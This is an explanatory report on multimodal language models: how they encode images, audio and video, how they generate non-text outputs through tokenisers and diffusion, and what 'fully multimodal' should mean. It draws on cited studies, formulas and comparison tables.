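# Multimodal language models: what they accept, what they generate and what counts as fully multimodal

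## How does a language model handle anything other than text?

A multimodal language model is a language model that works with at least one kind of data besides text. Researchers call each kind of data a modality, and this report covers text, images, audio and video. A model accepts a modality if it takes that kind of data as input, and generates a modality if it produces that kind of data as output. Many models accept images, audio or video but generate only text, while others also generate images, speech or video. All of them developed from language models built for text, and much of their design follows from that.

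### Text as a row of vectors

A language model reads and writes sequences of units called tokens. According to *Understand and count tokens*, Google's guide for developers who use its Gemini models, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens are about 60 to 80 English words. A short word such as "cat" can be a single token, and a long word splits into several. A model's vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use.

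The model first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) whose values are learned in training. Tokens that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In each layer, an operation called attention lets each position in the sequence draw on the others, so the vector for "bank" comes out differently after "river" than after "savings". From the final layer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. This loop is called next-token prediction, and an answer of 500 tokens ordinarily takes 500 rounds.

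A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors of equal length. These vectors can come from a photograph as well as from words, provided the network has been trained on such vectors. Most of the work of accepting an image is therefore converting its pixels into a manageably short sequence of vectors.

### From an image to a sequence

The obvious method, one token per pixel, costs too much. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 of them, and if attention compares every position with every other, one layer needs about 2.5 billion comparisons. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches instead. For an image H pixels high and W pixels wide, with patches p pixels on a side, the number of patches is

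N = (H × W) / p²

Dividing a 224 × 224 image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels gives 196 patches, which *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) contrasts with the image's 50,176 pixels. Using patches instead of pixels reduces the comparisons per layer to about 38,000 (196 × 196).

Each patch holds 16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each, or 768 numbers. The network lays these out in a single row and multiplies them by a matrix learned in training, which yields an embedding of the length the transformer takes. It then adds another learned vector to mark the patch's position in the picture. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that these position vectors contain no information about two-dimensional layout when training begins. The network has to learn from examples that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1.

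Their network sorted photographs into categories and produced no text. In a multimodal language model, a network of this kind serves as an encoder, which turns an image, a sound or a video into vectors that the language model can read. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, write the simplest arrangement as a formula, which in slightly adapted notation runs

output = G( LLM( Proj₁(E₁(m₁)), …, Projₙ(Eₙ(mₙ)) ) )

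Here each m is an input, such as a photograph or a recording, and each E is the encoder for that modality. Proj is a projection layer, which converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model (LLM) uses. G is the output head, which turns the language model's final vectors into a result. For text output, G gives probabilities over the vocabulary, as in any language model. Newer designs join the parts more tightly, and some drop the separate encoders.

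At one frame a second and 196 patches a frame, a minute of video comes to 60 × 196 = 11,760 vectors, not counting sound. Commercial figures are of the same order. Google counts 258 tokens for each video frame, or 66 at its low-resolution setting, and 32 tokens for each second of audio. At one frame a second, a minute of video with sound therefore takes about 17,400 tokens in full detail and about 5,900 in low. The sound alone takes 1,920 tokens, while a transcript of a minute of speech, at 150 words a minute, would take only about 200.

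Sampling video frames also discards information before the model computes anything. Gemini samples one frame a second by default, and Google warns that this can miss detail in rapid motion. If a ball crosses a goal line between two frames, the crossing is absent from the input. In September, *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) announced a feature that lets the model fetch the frames, audio or transcript it needs to answer a question, and look again at a higher frame rate where necessary. Google reports that this cuts token use by up to 88%.

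*OmniVinci* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the chip company NVIDIA that splits a video into frames and soundtrack, runs each through its own encoder, and sorts the resulting vectors by timestamp into one sequence. If a woman in the video strokes a dog and says "good boy", the vectors for the words land next to the vectors for the stroking. Either stream can be misleading on its own. While preparing training data, the team ran separate captioning models over the pictures and the sound of a film about a dive to the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the ocean. The captions from the pictures alone described a film about human technology, and those from the sound alone suggested one about the Earth's interior. OmniVinci is a text-output model, meaning that it accepts several modalities and generates only text. To get speech from it, a user attaches a separate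 text-to-speech program.

### Why accepting is easier than generating

Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a man in a grey hat and asks whether he is wearing a hat. The model can answer correctly in one token even if its encoder has lost the colour of the hat, the weave of the felt and the pattern on the wall behind him.

If a user asks for a picture of a man in a hat, the output contains 150,528 colour values even at 224 by 224 pixels. The values have to be consistent with one another, and they include those for the background, which the user didn't describe. A ten-second spoken reply contains 240,000 samples at 24,000 samples a second, a common rate for synthetic speech. Text is simpler to produce because the entries in a model's vocabulary are already pieces of text. Images and sound need a decoder, a network that turns the model's tokens or vectors back into pixels or an audible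 signal.

The encoders that work best for answering questions about images make it harder for a decoder to reconstruct those images. *Generation as Reverse Encoding* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that training for visual understanding suppresses variations that do little to distinguish one kind of thing from another. Many different images then share nearly the same vectors, so the decoder has no single correct image to reconstruct. In one of the paper's examples, a system that decodes such vectors turns a grey Christmas hat red, even though its decoder has 415 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 49 million for a conventional image decoder.

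*WinTok* (Guo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured the conflict between understanding and reconstruction on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. An encoder trained for understanding supported 81.7% accuracy at naming what was in the picture, compared with 18.3% for one trained to reproduce pixels. The pixel encoder was better at reconstruction, with an error score of 0.64 against 0.82 (lower is better). This gap may look small because the score, known as rFID, compares whole collections of images statistically, so one hat in the wrong colour would hardly change it.

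The conflict isn't inevitable, though. Guo and colleagues built an encoder that produces two sets of tokens, one for meaning and one for pixels, and it reached 82.0% on recognition and 0.41 on reconstruction. Other designs keep two separate encoders, which *G²TR* (2026) justifies on the grounds that generation and editing need low-level detail. Either way, the model carries information that a text-output model could do without. The section on image and video generation covers how image tokenisers produce that information and how developers train them.

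Many image and video generators supply the missing detail by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. In the version that Shi and colleagues use, training blends a clean example z with random noise ε to give (1 − t)z + tε, where t runs from 0 (all example) to 1 (all noise). The network learns to estimate the clean example from the blend. To generate, the system starts with pure noise at t = 1, estimates the clean result, moves part of the way towards it and repeats. One of their models takes 25 such steps in each of two stages. The network also receives a label or written request at each step, which steers the estimate. Broad shapes tend to settle before fine texture. Each step revises the whole picture, unlike next-token prediction, which fixes one piece at a time and keeps it. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so the method can handle a request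 that thousands of images would satisfy.

### One spoken question, two routes

A voice assistant can be built as a pipeline, a chain of separate models in which each passes its output to the next. Suppose someone hears a chime and asks the assistant, "Was that the doorbell?" A speech recogniser transcribes the words in the recording but leaves out the chime. The language model therefore replies without any information about the sound. A text-to-speech model then reads the reply aloud in a tone based only on its wording.

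Another approach uses a single network. Its audio encoder converts the whole recording, including sounds such as a chime, into vectors, and the network can use all of them to predict the answer. It then generates tokens that represent sound, which a decoder turns into a voice.

ChatGPT's Voice Mode was once a pipeline of this kind. *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that its language model, GPT-4, therefore missed tone, the presence of several speakers and background noise. GPT-4 also could not laugh, sing or express emotion in its replies. These limitations come from the hand-off between models and would remain even if each model were perfect. *TASTE2* (2026) notes that only text passes between the parts, so emotion, speaking rate and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech) cannot influence the language model. A developer can add labels to the transcript, such as "chime" or "second speaker,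 annoyed", but only for sounds that someone thought to label. OpenAI trained GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, as one network across text, vision and audio.

Giving a network the raw audio makes this information available, and it is a further question whether the network uses it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this on four models that accept speech and answer in text. For each of the three whose weights are public, Billa built a pipeline around the same underlying language model, so that any difference would come from the handling of the audio. The relevant quantity is what Billa calls the acoustic surplus of a task:

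surplus = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

I(A; Y) is the amount of information that the audio A carries about the right answer Y, and I(T; Y) is the amount that the transcript T carries. The difference, I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), is the information lost in transcription. It is close to zero for a factual question but may be most of the relevant information when the answer depends on recognizing sarcasm.

On tasks where a transcript was enough, Ultravox behaved almost exactly like its pipeline. When both misjudged the topic of a news item, they gave the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Both also mistook "mountie" for "Amante" in a question about a Canadian policeman, and so placed him in New York instead of Toronto. A strong pipeline identified the speaker's emotion in 51.8% of clips, compared with 43.6% for the best of the three open models, even though direct access to the audio should have helped. Only Google's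 Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the pipeline on sarcasm, with 68.1% against 60.0%, and it tied with the pipeline on emotion.

These models are small or old by the standards of December 2026, so their scores shouldn't be assumed to apply to current voice systems. They also all answered in text, so the experiment tested only how they handle spoken input. The Gemini result suggests that a network can both receive a tone of voice and make use of it, but the open models show that a network can receive the tone without using it.

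Pipelines also have advantages unrelated to accuracy. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a current guide for developers, recommends them where someone needs to inspect the text between stages, run policy checks before the assistant speaks, or replace one component without changing the others. Its sample pipeline uses GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models on the market, as the middle stage. A network that handles speech directly can also work with other models. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* (Uberti and Malkani, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-Live, whose voice model takes in and produces audio itself but passes harder questions to a separate model such as GPT-5.5 while the conversation continues.

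## What should count as fully multimodal?

"Fully multimodal" has no agreed meaning, and researchers and developers use "multimodal", "omni-modal", "any-to-any" and "native" for very different systems. At least six conditions are in use: accepting many modalities, generating many, accepting and generating the same ones, handling them all in one network, mixing several kinds of output in one reply, and offering all of this to users. Some are easy to meet, and a system that meets one may not meet another.

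### Inputs, outputs and symmetry

The weakest condition concerns only inputs. OmniVinci, the NVIDIA model described in the previous section, meets it by accepting text, images, audio and video. It seems fair to call such a model multimodal, but "fully multimodal" is harder to defend because the model can't generate most of what it accepts, including images.

Other definitions also consider outputs. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly released models, uses the label "any-to-any" in its list of tasks for models that understand two or more modalities and output two or more. A model that handles text and images but not audio would qualify. Hugging Face's *Multimodal Generation*, a guide for programmers, sets a stricter standard, under which models can generate any modality they accept, though two of its three worked examples call for a text reply. *vLLM-Omni* (2026), a paper on software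 for running these models, uses "any-to-any" for every model with multiple input and output modalities, although, according to a footnote, some of them generate only text and images, or only text and audio.

Requiring a model to accept and generate the same modalities excludes models whose inputs and outputs differ, but an ordinary text chatbot still qualifies because it accepts and generates text. The definition therefore also needs a list of required modalities, and papers count modalities differently. *AnyGPT* (Zhan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) treats speech and music as two modalities because their content differs so much, though both are audio. *MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) presents a model with 15 modalities. These include depth maps (which record how far each point in a scene is from the camera), outlines of objects and several kinds of numerical image description, but neither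 audio nor video. Under the broader division into text, images, audio and video, MODUS covers two of the four.

### A roadmap with two axes

In May 2026, An and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to sort these systems. They classify a model by which modalities it accepts and generates, and separately by how deeply it combines them internally.

Multimodal models fall into three categories by their inputs and outputs. A multi-to-text model turns any mixture of modalities into text. A multi-to-target model turns a mixture into one modality other than text, such as video. A multi-to-multi model turns any subset of its modalities into any subset, and uses the same network for understanding and generation.

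An accompanying table, limited to open models and those with a documented structure, lists 15 models as multi-to-multi. Six handle only text and images, four add video, four add audio instead, and one handles only text and audio. None accepts or generates all four modalities.

Models in the multi-to-target category are supposed to output a single non-text modality, but the table includes LTX-2.3, which generates video and sound together, and Qwen3-Omni, which generates text and audio. The individual entries are therefore a more reliable guide to what a model can produce than the category name.

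The other axis is fusion, the stage at which information from different modalities comes together. Late fusion is the arrangement in the earlier formula, with separate encoders and an attached output head, and An and colleagues describe its language model as blind to the raw signals. Their formula for mid-fusion, in slightly simplified notation, is

output = Backbone( C( E₁(m₁), …, Eₙ(mₙ) ) )

Each input m still has its own encoder E. The new element is C, which feeds the encoders' features into the intermediate layers of a joint network, for example through additional attention layers. Early fusion dispenses with the separate encoders:

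output = Transformer( T(m₁) ∪ … ∪ T(mₙ) )

Here a single operation T maps every modality into one shared space, and one transformer processes the combined sequence from its first layer onwards.

How deeply a model integrates modalities is independent of which modalities it can generate. A text-output model can use early fusion, and a video generator can use mid-fusion, so a deeply integrated model may still be unable to generate images.

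### Disputes over "native"

An and colleagues reserve the word "native" for mid-fusion and early fusion, and they see early fusion as the ideal. Some of their own examples fit the definitions poorly. They write that separate parts for perceiving and rendering disappear in multi-to-multi models, but they include Janus-Pro, which has one image encoder for understanding and another for generation. Their early-fusion formula has one operation T for all modalities, but AnyGPT, which they class as early fusion, has separate tokenisers for speech, images and music. In Mamoda2.5, also multi-to-multi, the main network produces a condensed plan and a diffusion module then renders the pixels. It is hard to see how this differs in principle from the attached head that excludes late-fusion models from the native category.

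Other researchers define "native" by how a model was trained. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) call a model native if its developers trained it from scratch on all its modalities at once, without starting from a finished language model or image encoder. A late-fusion model can be native in this sense, and so can one that answers only in text, as all of theirs do. AnyGPT is among the most native models under the other definition but isn't native under this one, because Zhan and colleagues built it on LLaMA-2, an existing text model.

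Shukor and colleagues also tested whether the stage of fusion matters. They trained 457 models, with up to 4 billion active parameters, on text and images and measured how the prediction error fell as the computing budget C grew. The error was proportional to C^−0.0492 with early fusion and to C^−0.0494 with late fusion, nearly the same rate. Early fusion did slightly better at small sizes and needed fewer parameters.

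The comparison is limited because the models were small and generated no images or sound. Their encoders and language models were also trained together, whereas An and colleagues have in mind late-fusion systems assembled from parts that other teams trained separately. Still, the result is a reason to leave early fusion out of the definition of "fully multimodal", since it made so little difference to what the models could do.

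### Sixteen pairs or 225 combinations

Under many definitions, "any-to-any" means that a model can accept any combination of modalities and generate any combination. For example, someone might send a photograph with a voice recording and want a written answer with a video. With four modalities, each is either present in the input or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 sets, or 15 without the empty one. The same holds for the output, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 combinations. The term may also sound like a narrower claim about pairs of one input modality and one output modality, such as text to image, audio to video, or image to image (editing a photograph). Four modalities give only 4 × 4 = 16 such pairs.

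For n modalities, there are (2ⁿ − 1)² possible combinations of input and output modalities. Two modalities give 9 combinations, three give 49, and the 15 modalities of MODUS give more than a billion. The formula doesn't account for order or quantity, so two photographs count the same as one, and a reply that alternates between text and pictures counts the same as one captioned picture.

Some researchers use the same name for a narrower ability. In *MUNITE*, Yeo and Sung (2026) describe a model that generates any subset of modalities from any other subset, provided the two don't overlap. With four modalities, that allows 50 combinations. (Each modality can be an input, an output or unused, which makes 3⁴ = 81 arrangements, but 31 of them lack an input, an output or both.) The restriction suits their purpose, because they treat a picture, a caption and a sound as views of one scene, and the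 model fills in the missing views. In a conversation, it would exclude most requests, because people who write a question usually expect some text back.

Developers can't collect training examples for every combination of media. Kieu, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Modaliff*, point out that examples combining text, image and audio are scarce, so they train on 800,000 image-text pairs, 184,000 image-audio pairs and 92,000 audio-text pairs. When a user supplies two inputs, their simpler method makes a prediction from each input alone and adds the two predictions. The model can then accept a combination that was absent from its training data.

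Kieu and colleagues acknowledge that adding predictions limits how well the model captures relationships between the inputs. The shortcut also fails when a user supplies a picture and a sound and wants a new picture, because the model never learned to predict one picture from another. They fix this by training the model further on captions that describe both inputs together.

"Any combination" can therefore mean that the software accepts every combination, that the developers trained the model on every one, or that somebody measured the model's results on every one. The first is much easier to achieve than the other two.

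### Two systems with the same list of outputs

In 2023 two research teams presented systems that accepted and generated text, images, audio and video. CoDi, which Tang, Yang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Any-to-Any Generation via Composable Diffusion*, consists of four diffusion models, one for each modality. The team trained its encoders so that a picture of rain, the sound of rain and the word "rain" would have similar vectors. Text served as the bridge, since captions exist for pictures, recordings and videos alike. When a user supplies several inputs, CoDi takes a weighted average of their vectors:

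prompt = α₁C(m₁) + … + αₙC(mₙ), where α₁ + … + αₙ = 1

Here C(m) is the vector for input m, and each α is that input's weight in the average. An average can be computed for any combination of inputs, so the model accepts any combination by design. For outputs, the team added attention layers that let each diffusion model use the others' unfinished results. They trained the models to generate outputs together on only three pairs (text with images, text with audio, and video with audio) and relied on the shared vectors for other combinations.

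The main results tables contain figures for 17 of the 225 combinations. Adding a sound to a text prompt raised the error score for images from 14.2 to 14.9 (lower is better) and the similarity between videos and the text from 0.2890 to 0.2912. The extra input did little harm, but the scores can't show whether CoDi used the sound, because neither measure takes sound into account.

NExT-GPT (Wu, Fei and colleagues, 2023) accepts and generates the same four modalities but is built quite differently. An existing encoder turns images, audio and video into vectors, which a projection layer passes to Vicuna, an existing language model with 7 billion parameters. If the reply should include a picture, Vicuna emits a few signal tokens along with its text. A second projection layer converts the vectors of these tokens into a form that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can use. Other existing generators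 produce audio and video in the same way. The team trained only 155 million of the system's approximately 12.4 billion parameters, or roughly 1%.

A list of inputs and outputs can't distinguish CoDi from NExT-GPT. Wu and colleagues criticise CoDi for having no language model at its core, because it can convert one modality into another but can't reason about what a user wants. NExT-GPT has a language model but relies on other teams' generators to produce visuals and audio. A plain pipeline that writes captions and sends them to three separate generators would have the same inputs and outputs too.

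Wu and colleagues argue that NExT-GPT is better than such a pipeline because passing information between models as written text introduces noise and passes on errors. They asked five volunteers to judge answers to 100 complicated requests for images. NExT-GPT scored higher than two existing systems and a version of itself that passed written captions to the image generator. This is some evidence that vectors carry more information than captions, though it comes from few judges and covers only images. However, one training objective pulls the signal vectors towards the image generator's own encoding of a caption, so the vectors may be closer to captions than the design suggests.

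### How much one network has to do

NExT-GPT thus falls between a pipeline and native generation, in which the network that reads the prompt also produces the output. *AR-Omni* (2026) applies a stricter standard and criticizes several earlier any-to-any models, including AnyGPT, because they leave most of the generation to external diffusion decoders.

AnyGPT's language model, for example, represents an image as 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 8,192. Each token carries at most 13 bits, so the image is limited to 416 bits, or 52 bytes, and the decoder has to supply nearly all the visible detail. AnyGPT's tokeniser uses 4,000 values for ten seconds of speech. The language model predicts the 500 that carry the content, and a second model fills in the other 3,500, which carry the speaker's voice and manner.

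However, a rule that everything must happen in one network would be hard to apply, because every system needs some kind of decoder. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, presents a single model for text, audio and vision as both input and output, but that model uses separate encoders to take in pictures and sound. Even MODUS, which handles all its modalities in one decoder, has two sets of parameters inside it, one for sequences such as text and one for picture-like data. It is better to treat "one network" as a matter of degree and to state which part does what.

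### Several outputs in one reply

A person who asks for an illustrated cake recipe wants text, a picture, more text and another picture, with the same cake throughout. A system that can generate both text and images will still fail at this if it produces only one kind of output per request. In Hugging Face's software, for example, the programmer sets a parameter to get audio or images from an any-to-any model. In NExT-GPT, the model itself determines the kind of output by generating signal tokens.

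Outputs in a mixed reply also have to agree with one another. If the request is "a dog barking on a beach", a picture of a terrier and the deep bark of a mastiff both fit it, but they don't belong together. Tang and colleagues measured this agreement by comparing the vectors of CoDi's outputs. When CoDi generated video and audio jointly from a text, their similarity was 0.255, compared with 0.240 when it generated them separately. The gain is small and the team devised the measure itself, but joint generation scored higher for every combination they reported.

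Yeo and Sung build the agreement into the mathematics. Their model first draws a single hidden description w that fits the inputs, and each decoder then works from that same w:

P(outputs | inputs) = ∫ P(output₁ | w) × … × P(outputₖ | w) × Q(w | inputs) dw

Q is the probability of each possible description given the inputs. In the example, w has to specify the breed before one decoder draws the dog and another produces the bark. Details that affect only one output, such as the exact pattern of the sand, can be left to that output's decoder. Like CoDi, MUNITE does this without a language model at its core, so a model can be any-to-any without being a multimodal language model.

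### Does it matter if everything passes through text?

Ye and colleagues, who developed MODUS, criticize systems such as NExT-GPT and AnyGPT for learning mainly to convert between text and other modalities. Such systems then convert one non-text modality into another through a text description. Suppose a user wants a photograph that matches a depth map of a room. If the intermediate description is "a chair beside a table", the photograph will contain both objects, but probably not at the right distance or angle, because the same words fit many rooms. The team instead trained MODUS on direct conversions, using 29 million images with matching depth maps, outlines, captions and other data.

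An experiment with MODUS indirectly supports the objection. The model estimated depth from photographs using information about what things are, information about fine visual detail, or both. Its error was 15.1 with the first kind, 6.9 with the second and 6.5 with both. In one case, the model given only the first kind still produced a chair but changed its shape. A written description would presumably preserve even less of the geometry.

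The objection applies most directly to pipelines that pass captions. NExT-GPT passes vectors instead, and AnyGPT can generate image tokens directly after music tokens, with no text in between. In both systems, text connects the other modalities during training, but how much detail is lost in use has to be measured case by case.

Another, simpler reply is that users care about results, not how the system is built. Hugging Face's definitions follow this logic, as they mention only inputs and outputs. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card gains nothing from knowing which network drew it. I find this convincing as long as the results are the same, but the doorbell chime in the previous section shows how they can differ.

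A practical test is to give the system something that words carry badly. A user could hum a tune and ask for it on the piano, or sketch a floor plan and ask for a photograph of the room. If the melody or the layout survives, the route is of little concern to the user. If it doesn't, a unified design is no consolation. (Whether unified models do better overall is a separate question, which depends on benchmarks and not on definitions.)

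### A checklist

Given these cases, it is reasonable to call a model fully multimodal if it accepts and generates text, images, audio and video, and can combine them in one reply. This definition doesn't depend on how many networks are involved, which the word "unified" describes better.

Availability is also separate from ability. When a developer switches off an output, the model can still produce it, but customers can't use it. Access also varies between models. Ye and colleagues released their models, data and code, while Wu and colleagues prohibit commercial use of NExT-GPT.

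Four questions cover most of what a buyer or reader needs to know:

1. Which of the four modalities does the system accept, and which does it generate?
2. Can it mix outputs in one reply, and which combinations has anyone tested?
3. What produces each output, and does that component receive tokens, vectors or a written request?
4. Which outputs can users get today, and on what terms?

The table applies them to three invented systems.

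| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | All four | Text, audio | All four |
| Generates | Text; its app adds images and speech | Text, audio | All four |
| Mixed replies | Yes, assembled by the app | Yes, tested | Yes, tested for 20 of 225 combinations |
| Source of the outputs | Separate generators that receive written requests | One network with a sound decoder | One network with image, sound and video decoders |
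| Open to users | Everything | Everything | Text and images |

Alder outputs only text, and the app built around it uses separate generators to produce pictures and speech. The app can't hum a tune back to a customer because its speech generator receives only words. The app also lacks video output, so neither it nor the model is fully multimodal.

Birch is unified, symmetric and completely available, but covers only two modalities. It may well be the best of the three for a telephone service, but calling it fully multimodal would mislead anyone who expected it to process images.

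The Cedar model meets the definition, so its developer can fairly describe it as fully multimodal, although nobody has tested 205 of its combinations. The service accepts four modalities but generates only two, so it will not qualify until customers can also get sound and video from it.

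## How does one network generate images and video?

A language model generates text by choosing tokens from a vocabulary, but images have no ready-made vocabulary. Developers have found three main ways around this. They can build a vocabulary of image tokens and have the model predict them the way it predicts text. They can train one transformer to generate text by prediction and images by diffusion. Or they can have the language model process the input and use its internal vectors to steer a separate diffusion network.

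### A vocabulary for pictures

An image tokeniser consists of an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The codebook is a numbered list of vectors, usually learned in training. The idea goes back to van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. Their encoder turns each region of an image into a vector z. The tokeniser then compares z with every entry e in the codebook and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

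k = the value of j that minimises ‖z − eⱼ‖

Suppose a codebook has three entries, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the encoder outputs (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances from the output to the entries are 0.85, 0.05 and 1.45, so the tokeniser records entry 2, the nearest. The decoder later receives (1, 0) and cannot recover the original (0.9, 0.2).

This rounding makes training awkward. A tiny change in z usually leaves the choice of entry unchanged, so errors in the final picture don't indicate how the encoder should improve. Van den Oord and colleagues get round the problem by computing the correction for the chosen entry and applying it to z, as if no rounding had taken place. Their training minimises, in slightly simplified notation,

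L = reconstruction error + ‖sg(z) − e‖² + β‖z − sg(e)‖²

Here sg ("stop gradient") means that the value in brackets is treated as fixed during training. The middle term therefore pulls the codebook entry towards the encoder's output, and the last term keeps the encoder's output close to the entry. The team set β to 0.25 and found that results varied little for values from 0.1 to 2.0.

An image of 128 by 128 pixels takes 393,216 bits in raw form. The team reduced it to a 32 by 32 grid of tokens from a codebook of 512 entries. At 9 bits per token, the grid takes 9,216 bits, a 43-fold reduction. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals. In a harsher test, the team compressed frames from a simulated 3D environment to three tokens, or 27 bits. Much of the room layout survived, but the decoder had to make up the texture of the walls.

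### Chameleon's 1,024 tokens

Chameleon, which Meta presented in 2024, put such tokens into a language model. According to Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, its tokeniser works on images of 512 by 512 pixels and has 8,192 codebook entries. Each image becomes 1,024 tokens, one for every block of 16 by 16 pixels. Since 8,192 is 2¹³, a token carries at most 13 bits:

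- tokenised image: 1,024 × 13 = 13,312 bits
- raw colour image: 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 = 6,291,456 bits

The tokens for the whole picture take up 1,664 bytes, 473 times less than the pixels and about as much as 280 words of plain English.

Once tokenised, an image is a list of numbers, like a text. Chameleon's transformer trains on sequences that mix the two and needs no new training objective. To generate an image, it predicts 1,024 image tokens one after another, and the tokeniser's decoder converts them into pixels. It can then continue with text, so the illustrated recipe from the previous section poses no special difficulty. Meta released Chameleon without image output, so *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) uses Anole, a derivative that generates text and images in one sequence.

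Image tokens, which typically correspond to parts of objects, are distributed differently from words. Chan and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in large image collections and compared the results with captions in natural languages. Languages have a few very common words and many rare ones, whereas image tokenisers use their vocabulary much more evenly, and nearly all of it appears within the first 100 images. Because few tokens are common and few combinations recur, the next token is harder to predict, so Chan and colleagues expect image models to need longer training on more varied data.

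Training on both kinds of token was also unstable. Chameleon's developers changed the normalisation inside the transformer, added a term to the loss and lowered the learning rate. When another Meta team left these changes out, training became unstable again.

The most visible weakness is small text. *TokBench* (2025) passed images through tokenisers, without a language model, and measured how much of the text in them remained readable. At 512 by 512 pixels, only 11.55% did with Chameleon's tokeniser. Even a language model that predicted every token perfectly would have produced mostly illegible signs and labels, because the decoder could not draw them clearly.

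### Emu3.5 and the cost of one token at a time

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took the same approach much further with a model of 34.1 billion parameters. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a vocabulary of 282,926 entries, 151,854 for text and 131,072 for images. The model represents a 512 by 512 image as 1,024 tokens. The table shows the share of text that stays readable after an image goes through each tokeniser, by text size. The Emu3.5 team measured its own tokeniser on the same benchmark.

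| Tokeniser and decoder | Small text | Medium text | Large text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 0.60% | 2.67% | 31.39% | 11.55% |
| Emu3.5, standard decoder | 12.99% | 39.59% | 71.97% | 41.52% |
| Emu3.5, diffusion decoder | 18.61% | 53.22% | 81.50% | 51.11% |

The bigger codebook can't account for all of this, because making it 16 times as large adds only four bits per token, which raises the total from 13,312 bits to 17,408. The rest probably comes from a bigger tokeniser (455 million parameters) and from training images that the team picked for their text and faces. The diffusion decoder takes the same tokens as the standard one but produces images at twice the resolution, so it has to supply the extra detail itself.

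Using more tokens per image also makes reconstruction more accurate. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024) reports that going from 256 tokens to 576 cut the reconstruction error from 2.43 to 0.99. But each extra token requires another prediction step.

Many entries in a large codebook can go unused, because the original method updates an entry only when it is the nearest one. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a Swiss open model that reuses Emu3.5's tokeniser, notes that earlier methods left most entries of a large codebook unused. Emu3.5's training method, index backpropagation quantisation, keeps them in use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) uses a fixed codebook instead of a learned one. Its 196,560 entries are points of the Leech lattice, a very regular arrangement in 24 dimensions, and only the networks around it are trained.

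Slow generation was a bigger obstacle than limited detail. A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens, and Emu3.5 needed 512 seconds to predict them one at a time. Its developers then trained it further to start with random tokens for the whole picture and revise them all together over several steps. Each image token can draw on every other token in the image and on the text before it. This cut the time to 22 seconds, or 10 with optimised software, while scores on three tests of generation and editing stayed the same or dropped by about 1% or less. The model still generates text one token at a time. The new method for images is a form of diffusion on discrete tokens, so this approach is closer to the next one than it looks.

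Emu3.5 learned from still frames and transcripts of about 63 million internet videos, or roughly 790 years of footage. The frames were on average about four seconds apart. The model can therefore continue a story or a walk through a building as a series of stills with text between them. It generates these stills natively, but continuous video requires a separate diffusion network, based on the existing video generator Wan2.2, which takes the tokens of the stills and fills in the motion.

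### One transformer with two losses

*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) keeps each image as continuous vectors instead of rounding them to entries in a codebook. The model learns to generate text by next-token prediction and images by diffusion.

First, an encoder compresses a 256 by 256 image into a 32 by 32 grid with eight numbers at each point. The encoder and its matching decoder form a variational autoencoder, or VAE, a pair of networks trained to compress images and restore them. The software then groups neighbouring points into 256 vectors and places these in the text sequence between a token that marks the beginning of an image and one that marks its end. A single transformer processes everything. Its training minimises

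L = L_text + λ × L_image

L_text = average of −log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

L_image = average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

The text loss is the usual one, which is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that came next. For the image loss, the software mixes random noise ε into the image to make xₜ, and the model estimates that noise from xₜ, the noise level t and the preceding context c. The version of diffusion in the first section estimates the clean image instead, but either estimate can be worked out from the other. The team set the weight λ to 5.

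Attention also works differently for the two kinds of data. A word can draw only on what comes before it, since otherwise the model could look up the answer it is supposed to predict. The patches of an image can all draw on one another, as well as on any earlier text or images. In a model with 760 million parameters and simple layers for converting images, letting patches attend in both directions improved the image error score from 61.3 to 20.3.

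When someone asks for a picture, the model writes text until it produces the token that marks the start of an image. The software then appends 256 patches of pure noise. At each step, the model estimates the noise in all the patches, and the software removes some of that noise and replaces the old patches with the cleaner ones. After 250 steps, the software adds the end marker and the model resumes writing text.

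Zhou and colleagues compared this method with Chameleon's by training both from scratch at several sizes, with the same data, the same computing budget and nearly identical image encoders. The table gives results for the largest models, which have 7 billion parameters. The last column shows the computing Transfusion needed to match Chameleon's result, as a percentage of what Chameleon used.

| Measure | Transfusion | Chameleon's method | Computing needed to match |
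|---|---|---|---|
| Image error score (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 2.9% |
| Match between image and prompt | 25.5 | 24.3 | 31.9% |
| Quality of captions | 27.2 | 18.0 | 21.8% |
| Accuracy on text questions | 61.5% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

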